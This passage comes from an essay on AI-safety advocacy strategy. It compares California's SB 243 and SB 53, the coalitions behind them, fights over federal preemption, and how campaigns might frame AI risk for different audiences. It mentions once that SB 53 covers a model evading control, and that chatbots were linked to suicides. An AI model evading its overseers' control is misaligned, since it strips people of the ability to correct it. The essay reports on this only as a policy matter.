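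The table draws on two analyses by legislative staff, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) and *SB 243* (2025), which list the supporters each bill had shortly before it passed.

| | SB 243 (companion chatbots) | SB 53 (frontier models) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sponsors | None | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action |
| Listed supporters | 3 | 48 |
| Listed opponents | 5 | 8 |
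| Assembly vote | 59 to 1 | 45 to 7 |
| Main duties | Guard against suicide and self-harm content, tell users that the chatbot is not human, remind known minors to take breaks | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns |
| Lost before passage | Independent audits | Independent audits |

SB 243, which addressed the specific threat, passed by a wider margin, but SB 53, which addressed the broad challenge, had a much larger coalition. The number of supporters is a crude measure, because a small research group counts as much as a union with many thousands of members. Child-safety groups had also withdrawn their support for SB 243 by then, while most of SB 53's supporters stayed.

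Neither SB 243 nor SB 53 can replace the other. SB 243 applies only to companion chatbots and requires no tests for dangerous abilities. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the incident must also fall into a listed category, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that evades control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, SB 53's definition would probably not cover them.

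SB 53's definition turns a broad worry into a short list of events and thresholds that a company can check, which shows that legislators don't have to write law in terms of extinction.

### Whether one campaign helped the other

The campaign on frontier models did not grow out of the chatbot campaign. The legislature was already considering SB 1047 in early 2024, months before Setzer's death became national news, and Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Economic Security California Action describes SB 53 as the end of a "multi-year campaign of advocacy for AI safety". Only one organisation, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, appears on both lists of supporters.

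Groups concerned with children supported SB 53, including Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight and the Children's Advocacy Institute. More than 20 technology and youth-safety organisations also wrote to Newsom supporting the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. They argued that children might be safer today if similar rules had existed when social media began. Encode was one of the main organisers of this coalition. The letter used a familiar harm to support a law on an unfamiliar one, which is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, but nobody knows whether it influenced Newsom. He had already received the experts' report, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

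The best evidence that present-day concerns can protect broader rules is a US Senate vote in summer 2025. Senator Ted Cruz wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have threatened SB 53, then not yet passed. Governors, unions, faith groups and more than 100 organisations for consumers and children opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, Axios (2025) reports. *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (MacKenzie) includes a statement by Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who attributed the defeat partly to the threat to laws that protect children, artists and consumers. His group helped to organise the opposition, so it has reason to stress the coalition's role. Opponents had also warned states that they could lose federal money for broadband, which may have swayed senators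 who cared little about AI.

Supporters of the ban soon tried to divide this coalition. Shortly before the vote, Cruz offered a compromise with exceptions for child safety and for a Tennessee law that protects musicians' voices, according to PBS, but there was no exception for frontier models. The compromise collapsed because Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew from it. Child-protection campaigners had also rejected it. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation called the compromise "misguided" and thought it would make matters worse.

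In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that asked for a federal law to override state rules on AI. Tech Policy Press reports that his administration added an exception for child-safety laws between the draft and the final version. The other exceptions include data centres and states' own purchases of AI, but not the safety of frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The California State Association of Counties' *Federal Executive Order on State Artificial Intelligence Lawmaking* warned that the federal government might challenge California's AI laws, and named SB 53 as the most notable.

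The trade became more explicit in June 2026, when the White House was negotiating a package that would block state AI laws for three years in return for federal laws on children's online safety, AI copies of people's voices and faces, and age checks. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

The third step in the argument for starting with everyday harms looks like the weakest. Legislators can often satisfy a narrow demand without the broader rule, and may even give up the broader rule to get the narrow one passed. Groups that care about children will help defend rules on frontier models as long as both causes face the same threat. An AI-risk organisation that depends on such allies needs them to agree in advance to refuse a separate deal.

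### Shallow fixes

Critics can cite SB 243 as proof that narrow campaigns produce shallow remedies. After parents testified about deaths, one of the remedies in the final law was a requirement that chatbots remind children to take a break every three hours. The law also lets injured users sue, which could matter more, but the groups that knew the subject best thought it contained too many concessions.

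SB 53 also lost much of its strength, which is a problem for this criticism. Before it passed, legislators dropped its independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some reportable incidents to those that had already caused harm. They also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Industry pressure can weaken a law of any scope. A narrow campaign can also end when it succeeds. Parents who wanted a law on chatbots may feel their work is done when they get one, but few people who fear extinction would feel that way about a reporting requirement.

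### Being open about the main worry

Suppose a group spends nearly all its money on preventing extinction but presents itself as a child-safety charity. It works with parents for two years, and then a newspaper publishes a memo that describes children as the "most persuasive entry point". The parents may feel used, and legislators may wonder what else the group left out. No experiment has measured how much trust a group would lose after such a discovery, but one that asks companies to be transparent would be especially likely to lose it.

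A group can honestly start with a smaller worry if its audience can easily learn its main concern and it states that concern truthfully when asked. A doctor may likewise discuss a patient's cough before the smoking. The Engagious script meets this standard because it begins with familiar problems and goes on to catastrophe, so listeners hear about both.

Even an open campaign can give the wrong impression. The coalition's letter on SB 53 made a fair comparison with social media, but a hurried reader might conclude that the law protects children from chatbots. The coalition could have prevented this by adding a sentence to explain that SB 53 concerns much larger disasters and that children need other laws as well.

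### Warnings that sell the product

Some people see extinction warnings from AI companies as advertising. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes this case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that AI companies need investors and customers to believe that they sell the most powerful technology in history. If people believe a technology could destroy civilisation, they will also expect it to handle everyday tasks such as answering emails. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real, but he thinks the warnings help to sell the product whether or not the speaker intends it.

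In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) supports the title's claim with evidence about who warns of AI risk. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, took part in a long discussion of the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Several researchers have left AI companies to warn the public, sometimes giving up a lot of money. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and so is a participant in this dispute, but anyone can check these facts.

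They are good evidence against a corporate plot but weaker evidence against Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can still impress investors. Public distrust of AI executives, which also appeared among conservatives in the July focus groups, is a practical problem whatever the executives' motives.

Campaigners can use AI companies' warnings as admissions of risk, even when those warnings sound like boasts in advertisements. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Fight for the Future, a group best known for opposing surveillance and military uses of AI, says people should distrust the industry but believe it about the danger. The group wants independent experts and affected communities to help write rules for both the harm companies have already caused and future harm. Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that developers themselves warned of serious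 risks and had promised to manage them, so a law could hold them to that promise.

### Popular topics and large risks

An organisation that chooses its topics by their appeal may work on the wrong ones. Message tests show what an audience already cares about, while the main purpose of foresight is to find dangers that people have overlooked. If the Millennium Project had dropped every challenge that tested badly, readers would learn little from its list.

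A well-known advocate of longtermism raised a related problem in reply to proposals like the Open Philanthropy memo. He argued that movements should promote their goals and not only the means, because the best means can change. People who give up meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which causes more animals to suffer. Someone who learns that AI matters enormously, but not why future generations matter, might decide to speed it up for the benefits it could bring within their own lifetime. By the same reasoning, a supporter who joined a group to protect teenagers from chatbots has no particular reason to stay when it turns to biological weapons.

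A large risk doesn't justify ignoring smaller ones. Albergotti (2026) warns in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who simply believe predictions of extinction will miss other real dangers, such as economic upheaval. To avoid neglecting either large or smaller risks, an organisation does best to estimate which dangers are largest before it looks at any message test, then use the tests to decide how to explain them. If a danger is important but unpopular, the organisation can still work on it quietly with officials, as writers of risk registers do.

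### Choosing an approach for each audience

The right opening depends on the audience and what the organisation wants from them. In the table, "tested" means researchers compared the approach with an alternative, and "inferred" means the advice is based on another subject, a single case or general reasoning.

| Audience and aim | Advice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public: attention | Use simple words in the headline | Tested on news; tiny effect |
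| Public: attention | Tell a broad danger as a concrete story | Inferred from *AI 2027* |
| Public: willingness to act | Open with a harm that people already care about | Tested on AI, but only up to spring 2026 |
| Public: belief in the larger danger | Describe a real incident in place of a company leader's warning | Inferred from focus groups |
| Public: political action | Show that earlier campaigns worked and ask for one definite step | Tested on climate change; inferred for AI |
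| Legislators: a new law | Translate the danger into named events, thresholds and duties | Inferred from SB 53 |
| Legislators: a lasting coalition | Agree with allies beforehand not to accept separate deals | Inferred from the fight over state laws |
| Officials: use of a foresight report | Name the body that should respond to each danger | Inferred from British projects |
| Recruits: interest | State the extinction risk plainly and leave the philosophy for later | Inferred |

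The tested advice for addressing the general public covers only how a message opens. A group can begin with job losses, describe the break-in at Hugging Face, and then explain that it also fears extinction. No experiment has compared this order with the reverse, so the group should test both.

Unlike the public, legislators can act alone, and they need to know what a law would say. A short explanation of the danger and a page of draft text will probably help them more than a moving story. Stories still matter when a bill needs votes, as Garcia's testimony suggests. An organisation should also tell legislators what a narrow law leaves uncovered, or they may believe they have dealt with the whole subject.

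People need stronger reasons to choose a career in AI safety than to vote, because a career takes far more time and effort. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the whole field of AI safety can reduce that chance by a tenth, and one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the work. That researcher lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. In a population of seven billion, this saves 7,000 lives on average, but the researcher's own chance of survival improves by less than people can gain from exercise. Fear for their own lives may be enough for people to support a law, but the career is worthwhile only if they care about others. Recruiters who leave out longtermism therefore still need to appeal to concern for other people.

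*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after the Harvard book talk, people were more confident in their estimates of the risk, and 96% agreed that it should be a global priority. Nearly as many had agreed beforehand, and people who agree may still not apply for a job working on the problem. A university group could test the Open Philanthropy proposal cheaply. It could send half of the new students an invitation about preventing extinction and the other half an invitation about doing the most good, then count how many in each group finish the course and how many work on the problem two years later.
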